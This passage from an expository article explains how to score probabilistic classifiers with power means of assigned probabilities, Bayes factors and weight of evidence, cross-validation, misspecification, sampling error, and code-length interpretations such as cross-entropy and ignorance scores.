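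Nelson describes the outer two as upper and lower error bars. They measure how much the assigned probabilities vary, not how uncertain the average is. If the test set held a million photographs with the same mix of probabilities, all three numbers would stay the same, whereas a standard error would shrink almost to zero. He considered using the standard deviation of the logarithms, the more familiar measure of spread, but rejected it partly because the resulting range can include probabilities above 1. For the five photographs, the log losses average 0.767 with a standard deviation of 0.795, so one end of the range is a log loss of −0.028, which corresponds to a probability of 1.03.

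The power −2/3 comes from physics. Constantino Tsallis had generalized the entropy formula for systems whose parts strongly influence one another, and Nelson describes the strength of that influence by a number $\kappa$, the coupling. With $\kappa = 0$ the theory yields the normal distribution. Positive values give curves with heavy tails, and negative values give curves that stop at a finite distance from the centre. The coupling determines the power of the mean:

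$$r = \frac{-\alpha\kappa}{1 + d\kappa}$$

Here $\alpha$ is 2 for bell-shaped curves and $d$ is the number of dimensions, which Nelson sets to 1. The arithmetic mean, $r = 1$, then requires $\kappa = -1/3$. The theory pairs each curve of finite width with a heavy-tailed one by replacing $\kappa$ with $-\kappa/(1 + d\kappa)$, which turns $-1/3$ into $1/2$. Putting $\kappa = 1/2$ into the formula gives $r = -2/3$, so Nelson calls the −2/3 mean the conjugate of the arithmetic mean.

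The conjugate of the arithmetic mean has, in general, the power $-\alpha/(\alpha + d)$, so other settings give other powers. The power would be −1/2 in two dimensions, and also for curves of the exponential type, with $\alpha = 1$. Neither $\alpha$ nor $d$ describes the classifier under test, so −2/3 is best treated as a convention. The −2/3 mean also has a less concrete meaning than the harmonic mean, whose total is the expected number of draws. In 2011 Nelson and colleagues used powers of 0.5 and −0.5, partly because the cost function for 0.5 resembles that of the Brier score.

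The arithmetic mean (Decisiveness) and the −2/3 mean are not proper scores, because a forecaster does not always maximize their expected value by reporting what he believes. Suppose he thinks a photograph shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. If he reports these probabilities, his expected assigned probability is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If he reports certainty in the cat, it is 0.7, so Decisiveness rewards exaggeration. Under the −2/3 mean his best report for the cat is 0.62, which is too cautious. Only the geometric mean makes 0.7 the best report. Nelson acknowledges that the other means are not proper. This does little harm when he uses them to diagnose a classifier, but anyone who chose between classifiers on Decisiveness alone would favour overconfident ones.

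### Tests on simulated data and handwritten digits

In their 2011 paper, Nelson and colleagues tested their measures on 2,000 handwritten digits from Dutch utility maps, half for training and half for testing. They trained six classifiers on different descriptions of the same images and combined their probabilities in several ways. Individually, the classifiers got between 26 and 327 of the 1,000 test digits wrong. Naive Bayes, which multiplies the six probabilities as if the descriptions were independent, pushed the results towards 0 and 1. Its score was nearly perfect at high positive powers but collapsed once the power fell to about −0.2. Combining the six probabilities by their geometric mean gave better results at power 0 than either naive Bayes or ordinary averaging. Here the power means were useful because they revealed the overconfidence of naive Bayes, which counted the same evidence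 repeatedly by multiplying probabilities from the same images.

Nelson's later simulation, in which a model without tails scored zero, isolates overconfidence. He drew data from two ten-dimensional normal distributions, one for each class, with variance 1 in every dimension and centres one unit apart along each. Each model learned the centres and the variance from only 25 samples, and Nelson varied how quickly the model's tails fell away and how many of the ten dimensions it used.

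| Model | Geometric mean score | Cases classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.63 at its best, with six dimensions | 84% |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.69 with six, eight and ten dimensions | 86% with ten dimensions |
| Finite width (compact support) | 0 even with two dimensions | 75% with four dimensions, 67% with ten |

The data were normal, yet the normal model did worse than the heavy-tailed one because it used estimates from 25 samples as if they were exact, and the errors accumulated with each dimension. Beyond six dimensions, its classification did not improve and its geometric mean fell. With all ten, its Robustness dropped to zero. The statistician William Gosset recognized, when he devised Student's t-distribution, that someone who estimates a normal distribution from a small sample should use a curve with heavier tails. Nelson's heavy-tailed model is a version of that distribution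 with about six degrees of freedom, a number he did not tune.

Using all ten dimensions, a model that knew the true centres and variance would have classified about 94% of cases correctly and scored about 0.87. The heavy-tailed model therefore recovered only part of the loss.

The finite-width model's score of zero is harder to interpret, because it would be zero whether one case or half of them fell where the model had put no probability. Nelson recommends choosing a limit in advance, such as 0.01, and keeping all reported probabilities between that limit and one minus it.

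The geometric mean separates the normal and heavy-tailed models more clearly than classification accuracy does, since their accuracies are only two points apart. That does not make the geometric mean the right average. Nelson did not compare it with the Brier score, which also penalizes confident errors, though less severely.

### Image classifiers and later uses

In a 2020 study, George and colleagues applied all three measures to AlexNet and DenseNet. They used both the reported probabilities and "measured" ones, which reflect how often the network was right at similar reported probabilities. Following Nelson, they also divided the gap between measured Decisiveness and Robustness by the gap between the reported ones. A ratio below 1 is supposed to indicate overconfidence. The table gives reported values first, then measured ones, and the last column gives this ratio, calculated from these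 figures.

| Network and data | Decisiveness | Geometric mean | Robustness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, traffic signs | 0.973 / 0.962 | 0.913 / 0.913 | 0.603 / 0.679 | 0.76 |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.939 / 0.920 | 0.831 / 0.828 | 0.437 / 0.505 | 0.83 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.465 / 0.444 | 0.063 / 0.185 | 0.054 / 0.054 | 0.95 |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 0.607 / 0.573 | 0.148 / 0.304 | 0.085 / 0.087 | 0.93 |

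George and colleagues conclude that the reported and measured figures agree remarkably well and that all four classifiers are slightly overconfident. Their geometric means on ImageNet do not fit that description, since the measured value is three times the reported one for AlexNet and twice the reported one for DenseNet. The ratio is misleading here too, because it makes the ImageNet classifiers look closer to ideal than the traffic-sign ones, even though the two geometric means are nearly equal on traffic signs.

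Part of the explanation is their floor of 0.005. At power −2/3, a picture at the floor adds 34 to the total and a perfectly classified one adds 1, so if 18% of the pictures were at the floor, Robustness would be 0.054 even if the rest were perfect. The floor largely determines the lower end of the gap, and the ratio does not depend on anything between the two ends. For DenseNet on traffic signs, Robustness fell from 0.708 with a floor of 0.05 to 0.019 with none, while Decisiveness stayed at 0.938. A Robustness figure is therefore almost impossible to interpret without knowing the floor.

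Decisiveness does not generally equal classification accuracy when a classifier reports its uncertainty perfectly, although George and colleagues state that it would. For example, a classifier that always gives 0.7 to one of two classes and is right 70% of the time has an accuracy of 0.7 and a Decisiveness of 0.58. Perfect reporting would make accuracy equal the average probability given to the classifier's first choice, whereas Decisiveness is the average probability given to the true class.

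In *Coupled VAE*, Cao and colleagues extended the measures from classifiers to a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. They trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and recorded the probability the model gave to each image. The arithmetic mean was 10<sup>−15</sup>, the geometric mean 10<sup>−37</sup> and the −2/3 mean 10<sup>−77</sup>. They then replaced the training objective with one based on the generalized entropy, which penalizes very improbable images more heavily, and both the geometric and the −2/3 mean improved. *On the uniqueness of the coupled entropy* (2025) cites *Coupled VAE* along with later work by Nelson on "coupled free energy", a related training objective. Nelson co-authored the studies of digits, image classifiers and autoencoders, so they are not independent evidence that others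 find the three measures useful.

The MNIST probabilities differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, so the arithmetic mean, Decisiveness, describes the easiest images. Among 10,000 images, a single one with a probability of 10<sup>−11</sup> is enough to bring the arithmetic mean to 10<sup>−15</sup>, however small the others are. The geometric mean lay near the peak of the distribution. It can also be converted to a figure per pixel. If the probability of an image is the product of the probabilities of its 784 pixels, 10<sup>−37</sup> per image is a geometric mean of 0.90 per pixel. The other two means cannot be converted this way, because the power mean of a product is not in general the product of the power means.

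## Comparing classifiers by Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem gives a reason to multiply the assigned probabilities. To decide which of two classifiers to believe, we need the probability each gave to the whole list of N true labels, which is its geometric mean score raised to the power N.

### From scores to odds

Treat each classifier as a hypothesis. Under hypothesis A, true classes occur with exactly the probabilities that classifier A gives them, and under hypothesis B they occur with B's. An observer starts with some odds between the two hypotheses and then learns the labels of N independent cases. Bayes' theorem gives

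$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{labels})}{P(B \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{\prod_i p^A_{i,\text{true}}}{\prod_i p^B_{i,\text{true}}} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \left(\frac{G_A}{G_B}\right)^N$$

The ratio of two classifiers' geometric mean scores, raised to the power N, is the Bayes factor. Multiplying the prior odds between the classifiers by this factor gives the odds after observing the N labels. Classifiers do not assign probabilities to the photographs themselves, so the derivation assumes that the photographs are equally probable under both hypotheses, and their probabilities cancel.

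For animal classifiers A and B, the Bayes factor is 1.58 to the fifth power, or 10, all of it from the fox.

A small difference in scores can produce a large Bayes factor when there are many cases. Suppose classifier C scores 0.70 and classifier D scores 0.68 on the same 200 cases. The Bayes factor in favour of C is (0.70/0.68)^200, or about 330. An observer who began with even odds should favour C by 330 to 1, and one who began at 100 to 1 against C should favour it by 3.3 to 1. With the same scores on only ten cases, the factor would be 1.3.

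Raising the ratio of scores to a power also magnifies rounding error. A score printed as 0.70 could be anything from 0.695 to 0.705, and one printed as 0.68 anything from 0.675 to 0.685, so the true Bayes factor could be anywhere between 18 and 6,000. Computing it from the unrounded log scores avoids this problem.

### Turing's factor and Good's weight of evidence

The logarithm of the Bayes factor is N times the difference between the two classifiers' average log scores. I. J. Good called this logarithm the weight of evidence, and he got the idea from wartime codebreaking.

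Alan Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War paper that appeared in a typeset edition in 2015, sets out what he calls the factor principle: the odds on a theory after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by the probability of the data if the theory is true and divided by their probability if it is false. His example, which uses invented statistics, is a man who may have died of heart failure. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. These facts have factors of 8/3, 2.4 and 10. If they are independent under both theories, the product is 64 and the final odds are 16 to 1.

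Codebreakers sometimes had to multiply thousands of such factors, so Turing added their logarithms instead. His unit was the deciban, and adding ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. The three facts add 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans.

The main use was against the German Naval Enigma. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, writes that Turing's section at Bletchley Park, Hut 8, faced 336 possible arrangements of the Enigma's wheels, too many for the available machines to search. Turing's statistical method, Banburismus, reduced the search by identifying the right-most wheel. It was named after the town of Banbury, where printers produced its sheets. Good joined Hut 8 in May 1941 as Turing's assistant.

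The wartime work was still secret when Good (1950) published *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. He credited Turing with the idea of a logarithmic unit but called it the "decibel" and presented it as borrowed from acoustics. He began to reveal the wartime source only in 1976. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979), he added that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used "weight of evidence" for a similar quantity in 1878.

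I. J. Good thought a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive. Over the 200 cases, C has an advantage of 25 decibans over D, an average of an eighth of a deciban per case, which is too small for anyone to notice by looking at single forecasts.

### Cases that depend on one another

Multiplying probabilities does not require independent cases if each probability takes account of the outcomes so far, as in a language model. The chain rule of probability

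$$p(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_N) = p(x_1) \times p(x_2 \mid x_1) \times \cdots \times p(x_N \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{N-1})$$

holds for any kind of dependence. For the five film frames of one animal, the classifier that gives cat 0.6 every time has a product of 0.078. Another classifier also gives cat 0.6 on the first frame but learns the right answer after each one, and it gives cat 0.98 on each of the other four. Its product is 0.55. Both numbers are genuine joint probabilities, but they belong to different hypotheses, since the first classifier treats the frames as unrelated. The Bayes factor of 7 in favour of the second classifier is its reward for recognizing that they show the same animal.

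The chain rule does not help when neither classifier is given the earlier answers, so independence remains an assumption about the test set. If five frames show the same cat, and one classifier gives cat a probability of 0.7 on every frame while the other gives it 0.6, the formula yields a factor of 2.16 in favor of the first. A single animal justifies a factor of only 1.17. Both hypotheses wrongly treat the frames as unrelated, so the calculation counts the same fact five times.

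In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), the statistician Philip Dawid introduced a general method based on one-step-ahead forecasts, which he called "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". A forecaster gives a probability for the first outcome, sees it, gives a probability for the second, and so on. Each forecast receives a score, and the total measures the forecaster's performance. Dawid's lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, add two conditions. The forecaster must not see an outcome before forecasting it, and the assessment must depend only on the forecasts actually made, not on those the forecaster would have made had events gone differently.

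With the log score, the difference between two forecasters' totals is the logarithm of the ratio of their joint probabilities, which is again the weight of evidence. Dawid points out that this gives the likelihood a meaning even if none of the models is true, because comparing likelihoods shows which forecaster put more probability on what happened. The method also applies to forecasters who don't use models, such as a meteorologist who decides each day's chance of rain by experience.

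### Models that are still learning

C and D were fixed before anyone scored them, but many statistical models have parameters that must be learned from data. Dawid distinguishes two ways of forecasting with such a model. A plug-in forecaster estimates the parameters from the data so far and treats the estimate as exact. A Bayesian forecaster averages the forecasts of all the possible parameter values, weighting each by its probability given those data.

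The simplest learning model for the animal photographs ignores the pictures and learns only how common each class is. Suppose it starts by treating all possible class frequencies as equally probable. After seeing n labels, it gives a class the probability (k + 1)/(n + 3), where k is the number of times that class has occurred. For the labels cat, dog, cat, cat, fox, it assigns probabilities of 1/3, 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and 1/7. Their product is 1/420, or 0.0024, and their geometric mean is 0.299. A plug-in forecaster using raw frequencies would have given dog a probability of zero for the second photograph, because it would have seen only one cat.

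The 1/420 is the model's marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the parameters, weighted by their prior probabilities. It is the same for any order of three cats, a dog and a fox. The constant forecast 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 had a product 3.6 times as large, but only because it used the test labels.

Most machine-learning researchers test models by cross-validation, which means training a model on part of the data, scoring it on the rest and repeating this with other splits. Leave-p-out cross-validation holds out p observations at a time and averages the log scores over every possible choice of them. Fong and Holmes (2019) proved in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log marginal likelihood is the sum of these averages for every p from 1 to N, the number of observations.

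| Labels used for training | Labels held out | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −1.099 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.178 |
| 2 | 3 | −1.222 |
| 3 | 2 | −1.254 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.287 |
| Total | | −6.040 |

The total is the natural logarithm of 1/420. The scores get worse with more training because the dog and the fox are each the only example of their class, so when either is held out, the training data contains no examples of its class.

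Fong and Holmes also proved that the log score is the only coherent choice, meaning that a model's total score does not depend on the order of the observations or on whether they arrive singly or in batches. The main step uses a model with only one possible parameter value, so observations don't change its predictions. If $g$ is the function that turns a loss into a score, scoring two observations separately must match scoring them together, so $g(a)\,g(b) = g(a+b)$ for any losses $a$ and $b$. Only exponential functions satisfy this. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the exponential of minus the loss is the likelihood.

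This argument for the logarithm is weaker than it first appears, because their definition of a score already includes a logarithm and the theorem allows other losses. A model that learned by squared error would have a coherent score based on squared error. The theorem establishes that a model should face the same criterion in testing as in learning. It has no bearing on fixed classifiers like C and D, because any score, including the Brier score, has the same sum over fixed forecasts regardless of their order.

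### The influence of the prior, and reused data

The first row of the table above gives the model's score before it has seen any data, so it depends entirely on the prior. Fong and Holmes note that a tenth of the terms in a marginal likelihood come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. They simulated 100 observations scattered around a straight line and compared three models under priors of different widths. The last column omits the predictions made with less than 10% of the data and is rescaled to 100 observations.

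| Model | Log marginal likelihood, moderate prior | Log marginal likelihood, vague prior | Vague prior, after training on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −158.82 | −158.82 | −153.80 |
| Straight line (true) | −156.26 | −160.81 | −150.91 |
| Quadratic | −157.80 | −166.93 | −152.30 |

With the moderate prior, the Bayes factor favours the line over the constant by 13 to 1. With the vague prior, it favours the constant by 7 to 1, because that prior spreads its probability over enormous slopes, so the line's first predictions are very poor. An even vaguer prior could make this error arbitrarily large. The preparatory training removes the problem.

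They found a similar effect in a classifier that predicted diabetes in 332 people. Widening the prior tenfold changed the Bayes factor for including a measure of family history from 2.9 to 0.95, although the estimated effect of family history hardly changed. After training on 10% of the data, the same widening changed the factor from 4.5 to 3.9. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and applications of proper scoring rules*, discuss replacing the log score with a different proper score as another remedy for extremely vague priors.

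None of this affects fixed classifiers on fresh data, where the only prior that matters is the odds between them. The data must be fresh because a classifier could otherwise memorize the labels. One that gave each of the five labels a probability of 1 would have a geometric mean of 1, and the formula would favour it over A by a factor of 46. However, there are 243 possible lists of five labels, and nobody could have known which one to memorize before seeing the labels. A fair test therefore spreads the prior evenly over all 243 memorizing classifiers. One of them assigns the true list probability 1 and the rest assign it 0, so their average is 1/243, and the factor is 5 in favour of A. The geometric mean for the whole family is 1/3, the same as for guessing.

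A milder form of this happens when someone tries many classifiers on one test set and reports the best. Cross-validation avoids using an observation in its own forecast, but *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a tutorial by Dawid, points out that the errors are still linked, because observation 1 helps to forecast observation 2 in one split and observation 2 helps to forecast observation 1 in another. In a prequential assessment, each observation helps to forecast only later ones.

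### When neither classifier is right

Posterior odds assume that one of the hypotheses being compared is true. Turing imagined three messages that all had V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th, and calculated odds of about 60 to 1 that this was a rule of the cipher rather than a coincidence. He then conceded that the argument was partly fallacious, because there were other explanations, such as a rule that applied only on that day. In the published discussion of Good's survey *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician Herman Rubin said that "the model given is, in practice, never correct."

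If neither classifier is right, the Bayes factor still converges on something. By the law of large numbers, the average log ratio approaches

$$\frac{1}{N}\ln\left(\frac{G_A}{G_B}\right)^N \;\rightarrow\; D_B - D_A$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the divergences of the two classifiers from the true probabilities, that is, the expected log score each loses by not using them. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the general result for a finite list of candidates. The posterior probability concentrates on the candidate with the smallest divergence, provided that every candidate has some prior probability and a finite divergence, and that there is no tie for the smallest.

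Suppose that 70% of pictures show cats and nothing in them helps to tell which. One forecaster always gives cat a probability of 0.9 and another always gives it 0.6. Their divergences from the true probabilities are 0.154 and 0.022, so after 200 typical pictures the odds favour the second by about 300 billion to 1. A Bayesian observer would be right to prefer the second forecaster, but badly wrong to be practically certain that the probability of cat is 0.6, since it is 0.7. Giving the first forecaster a weight of one third and the second two thirds would produce exactly 0.7, but Bayes' theorem moves all the weight to one of them.

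The comparison works less well when candidates tie. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), by Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, considers an observer who allows only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 when the truth is close to one half. If the truth is exactly one half, the two candidates are equally bad. Each outcome multiplies the odds by 4 or by 1/4, so the odds wander instead of settling. After 200 outcomes, there is an 83% chance that the odds favour one candidate by at least 256 to 1.

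For models with parameters, *Bayes factor consistency* (2016) describes the corresponding result, in which the Bayes factor eventually favours the model containing the distribution closest to the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, by Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart, gives conditions under which the posterior approaches the closest distribution in the model. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, by Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), shows by examples that the usual conditions are not enough. Grünwald and van Ommen report a classification problem with infinitely many candidates in which the posterior stays on bad ones forever, although the ones it favours keep changing. This problem does not arise when comparing a handful of finished classifiers.

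Misspecification weakens the Bayesian case for the geometric mean. If one of the classifiers is right, the Bayes factor identifies it, so the log score is the right guide. If none is right, the Bayes factor favors the one with the best expected log score, which is a reason to choose that classifier only if one already wants a good log score. Suppose an event has probability 0.95 and two forecasters give it 0.999 and 0.85. The second forecast has the smaller divergence from the true probability, but the first is closer in squared distance and so has the better expected Brier score. The Bayes factor would favor the second, but that gives a user of the Brier score no reason to prefer it.

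### Sampling error

The factor of 330 for C over D might be much less convincing than it sounds as evidence that C would also do better on new cases.

The log ratio for each case is ln(C's assigned probability / D's assigned probability). The mean of the 200 log ratios is ln(0.70/0.68), or 0.0290. If their standard deviation is 0.3, meaning that one classifier typically assigned about a third more probability than the other, the standard error of the mean is 0.3/√200, or 0.0212. The mean is then only 1.4 standard errors from zero. If the classifiers were equally good on average, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in six.

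Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the Bayes factor leaves out the possibility that the classifiers are equally good. A wartime result of Turing's, reported by Good, makes this precise. If the total weight of evidence for a true hypothesis follows a normal distribution, its variance in natural units is twice its mean. For independent cases, the mean log ratio is then half the variance of a single log ratio. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean is 0.045 if C's probabilities are exactly right and −0.045 if D's are.

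| True mean log ratio | What it would mean | Distance from the observed 0.029, in standard errors | Relative probability of the observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | C is exactly right | 0.8 | 0.752 |
| 0 | C and D are equally good | 1.4 | 0.393 |
| −0.045 | D is exactly right | 3.5 | 0.0023 |

The Bayes factor is the first relative probability divided by the last, which is 330. The first divided by the middle one is only 1.9. The 200 cases are therefore strong evidence that D's probabilities are not exactly right, but weak evidence that C is the better forecaster. Practical classifiers are seldom exactly right, so it is usually more useful to ask which one forecasts better, and the standard error can be used to judge that.

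With more cases, the two calculations would slowly come to agree. The log of the Bayes factor grows in proportion to N, while the difference measured in standard errors grows in proportion to the square root of N. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the difference would reach two standard errors at about 430 cases, where the Bayes factor would be about 250,000.

Even when one hypothesis is exactly right, the evidence varies a good deal. Good gives the example of an experiment with an expected weight of 16 decibans, a factor of 40, that has a one in six chance of yielding less than 4 decibans, a factor of 2.5.

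An interval for the mean log ratio converts easily into one for the ratio of geometric means:

1. Compute the log ratio for each case, and then the mean and standard deviation of these numbers.
2. Divide the standard deviation by √N to get the standard error.
3. Take the mean plus and minus 1.96 standard errors for a 95% interval. For C and D this runs from −0.0126 to 0.0706.
4. Take the exponential of both ends. The interval for the ratio of the two scores runs from 0.987 to 1.073.

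C's score could thus be anywhere from about 1% lower than D's to 7% higher. If the true ratio were at the low end of this interval, 200 cases would typically favour D by 12 to 1, and if it were at the high end, they would typically favour C by more than a million to 1.

The calculation must use the ratio for each case, because the two classifiers tend to score poorly on the same cases. If each classifier's log scores had a standard deviation of 0.6, treating the two sets of scores as independent samples would give a standard error of 0.06 instead of 0.021, and would hide differences that the paired comparison can detect.

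The interval also requires independent cases, or at least independent groups of cases. If the 200 cases were five frames from each of 40 films, one should sum the log ratios within each film and compute the standard error from the 40 totals. The interval also assumes that the mean is roughly normally distributed, which fails when a few cases dominate. For animal classifiers A and B, the log ratios are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2.303. The mean and the standard error are both 0.46, and neither can be used to estimate how often another fox will appear.

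## Code length, cross-entropy and perplexity

Measured in bits, the log loss is the length of a message that reports the true labels in a code built from the classifier's probabilities. This interpretation holds even when no classifier is exactly right, unlike the Bayesian one.

### Turning probabilities into code lengths

Shannon's 1948 paper on communication contains a simple example of such a code. A source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and their codewords are 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where each letter ends. The average length is 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits for a code that gives every letter the same length. In this code, a letter with probability $q$ takes exactly $-\log_2 q$ bits.

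Short codewords are in limited supply. Once A has the codeword 0, no other codeword can start with 0, so A has used up half of all binary strings. A codeword of length $\ell$ uses up a share $2^{-\ell}$, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1:

$$\sum_k 2^{-\ell_k} \le 1$$

This is Kraft's inequality, which limits codes just as the rule that probabilities sum to 1 limits forecasts. Shortening the codeword for one outcome eventually requires lengthening another, in the same way that raising one probability requires lowering another.

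Codewords have whole numbers of bits, but an outcome with probability 0.9 has an ideal code length of only 0.15 bits. Arithmetic coding solves this mismatch by encoding the whole list of outcomes at once. For the five animal photographs, the sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into parts for cat, dog and fox, in proportion to the classifier's probabilities for the first photograph. The sender keeps the part for the true class, divides it in proportion to the probabilities for the second photograph, and so on.

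| Photograph | True class | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0 to 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | dog | 0.135 to 0.855 | 0.72 |
| 3 | cat | 0.135 to 0.567 | 0.432 |
| 4 | cat | 0.135 to 0.351 | 0.216 |
| 5 | fox | 0.3294 to 0.351 | 0.0216 |

Each step multiplies the width by the assigned probability, so the final width is the likelihood, 0.0216. The sender transmits the digits 0101011. Every number whose binary expansion begins 0.0101011 lies between 0.3359 and 0.3438, inside the last interval. A receiver who has the same photographs and classifier can repeat the divisions and recover all five labels from these seven bits.

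Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, give the general formula. An arithmetic code needs $-\log_2$ of the joint probability, plus 1, rounded up to a whole number. For classifier A that is 5.53 + 1, rounded up to 7. Classifier B, which gave the fox 0.01, needs 10 bits, and a forecaster who gives every class one third needs 9. The overhead is always less than two bits for the whole list, however long the list is. With thousands of cases, the code length per case is therefore practically equal to the average log loss to base 2. If $L$ is the length without the overhead,

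$$G = 2^{-L/N}$$

The argument rests on two of Shannon's theorems about entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, the average code length when the code fits the true probabilities. By his coding theorem, a code can come as close as one likes to $H$ bits per symbol on long messages, and no code can do better. By the other theorem, a long message of $N$ symbols almost certainly has a probability of about $2^{-NH}$. The $N$th root of that probability, about $2^{-H}$, is the geometric mean score of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

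Shannon also proved that entropy is the only measure of uncertainty that satisfies three requirements. One is that the uncertainty of a choice made in stages adds up across the stages. This property is why the scores for "cat or not" and "dog or fox" multiply to the score for the whole question. Shannon wrote that the theorem mainly made the definition plausible, and that the real justification would come from the definition's consequences, such as the coding theorem.

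### The cost of wrong probabilities

Forecasters rarely know the true probabilities. In the earlier example, 70% of the pictures show cats and the rest show dogs, nothing in a picture helps tell which, and the forecaster always gives cat a probability of 0.9. A code built on this forecast uses 0.152 bits for each cat and 3.322 for each dog, an average of 0.7 × 0.152 + 0.3 × 3.322 = 1.103 bits per picture. A code built on the true probabilities uses 0.515 and 1.737 bits, an average of 0.881. The forecaster's error accounts for the difference of 0.222 bits per picture.

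The average length with the forecast's code is the cross-entropy, and the extra cost is the divergence. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$ separates them for any true probabilities $p$ and forecasts $q$:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_k p_k \log_2 q_k}_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \underbrace{-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{q_k}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

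Nelson puts the same relation on the probability scale, where the sum becomes a product:

$$\prod_k q_k^{\,p_k} = \prod_k p_k^{\,p_k} \times \prod_k \left(\frac{q_k}{p_k}\right)^{p_k}$$

For the forecast of 0.9, this gives 0.466 = 0.543 × 0.858. The table compares it with three other forecasts for the same pictures.

| Probability given to cat | Entropy + divergence (bits) | Cross-entropy (bits) | Geometric mean score |
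|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 + 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.543 × 0.921 = 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.881 + 0.031 | 0.912 | 0.543 × 0.979 = 0.531 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 + 0 | 0.881 | 0.543 × 1 = 0.543 |
| 0.9 | 0.881 + 0.222 | 1.103 | 0.543 × 0.858 = 0.466 |

The forecast of 0.9 costs more than knowing nothing and saying 0.5, although it points to the right animal and 0.5 points to neither.

The second factor is at most 1. It is the geometric mean of the ratios $q_k/p_k$, weighted by the true probabilities, and their arithmetic mean with the same weights is $\sum_k q_k = 1$. A geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only when all the ratios are equal, which here means that the forecast matches the true probabilities exactly.

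The ceiling of 0.543 applies to the long run, and a small sample can exceed it. If nine of ten pictures happen to show cats, the forecast of 0.9 scores 0.72. The ceiling also depends on what the forecaster can observe, because 0.7 is only the share of cats among pictures that the forecaster cannot tell apart. For a classifier that could recognise ears, the same pictures would have a lower entropy and a higher ceiling.

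### Estimating the two factors from a test set

The split would be useful for diagnosis, since a score can be low because the task is hard or because the probabilities are bad. The difficulty is that the true probabilities are unknown. Nelson estimates them from the forecasts themselves, in four steps:

1. Apply the limit on extreme probabilities, here 0.01.
2. Sort the reported probabilities and divide them into bins that hold equal numbers of cases.
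3. In each bin, count how often the class in question was the true one. This frequency is the estimated "source probability" for the cases in the bin.
4. Take the geometric mean of the source probabilities. Dividing the classifier's own geometric mean by this number gives the "divergence probability".

Nelson's worked example has two classes whose data come from heavy-tailed distributions and a model that assumes normal tails. The model scores 0.56 and the source 0.62, so the divergence factor is 0.90. The model loses 0.84 bits per case, about 0.69 from uncertainty in the data and the rest from the wrong tails. AlexNet on ImageNet scored 0.063 with its own probabilities and 0.185 with observed frequencies, so its divergence factor is 0.34, far worse than in Nelson's example.

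These numbers depend on the bins. Suppose a classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9 on ten pictures, eight of which show cats, and 0.6 on ten others, four of which do. Its geometric mean score is 0.522 for any choice of bins, but the split varies with that choice.

| Bins | Source factor | Divergence factor |
|---|---|---|
| One bin of 20 cases | 0.510 | 1.024 |
| Two bins of 10 cases | 0.556 | 0.939 |
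| 20 bins of one case | 1 | 0.522 |

With one case per bin, the observed frequency of the true class is always 1, so the method attributes the whole loss to the classifier. A single bin mixes pictures that the classifier had rightly separated, which pushes the divergence factor above 1, an impossible value for a real divergence. Nelson suggests refining the method with kernel methods or nearest neighbours, which replace the bins with smoother groups but still require a choice of group size.

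Even ideal bins would leave a bias in the classifier's favour. A forecaster who says 0.7 for every picture, when 70% show cats, gets a divergence factor of 1 even if the pictures are clear enough to identify every animal. The source factor measures the uncertainty left after learning the forecast, which can be much larger than the uncertainty left after seeing the picture. Nelson concedes a related problem, that cases with quite different features can receive the same reported probability. The split can therefore show that a classifier is miscalibrated, but a divergence factor near 1 is no evidence that a better classifier is impossible.

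### Ignorance scores for weather forecasts

Meteorologists have used the code-length interpretation without trying to estimate the entropy. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, imagine that two people, A and B, have the same forecast, and that A learns the outcome and must tell B. With the best code for that forecast, A needs $-\log_2 f_j$ bits, where $f_j$ is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Roulston and Smith call this quantity, which is the log loss in bits, B's ignorance, and they average it over many forecasts.

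They point out that the entropy of the weather is unknown, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether a forecasting system is perfect. But the entropy cancels when one subtracts the scores of two systems on the same days, so one can compare them without knowing the entropy.

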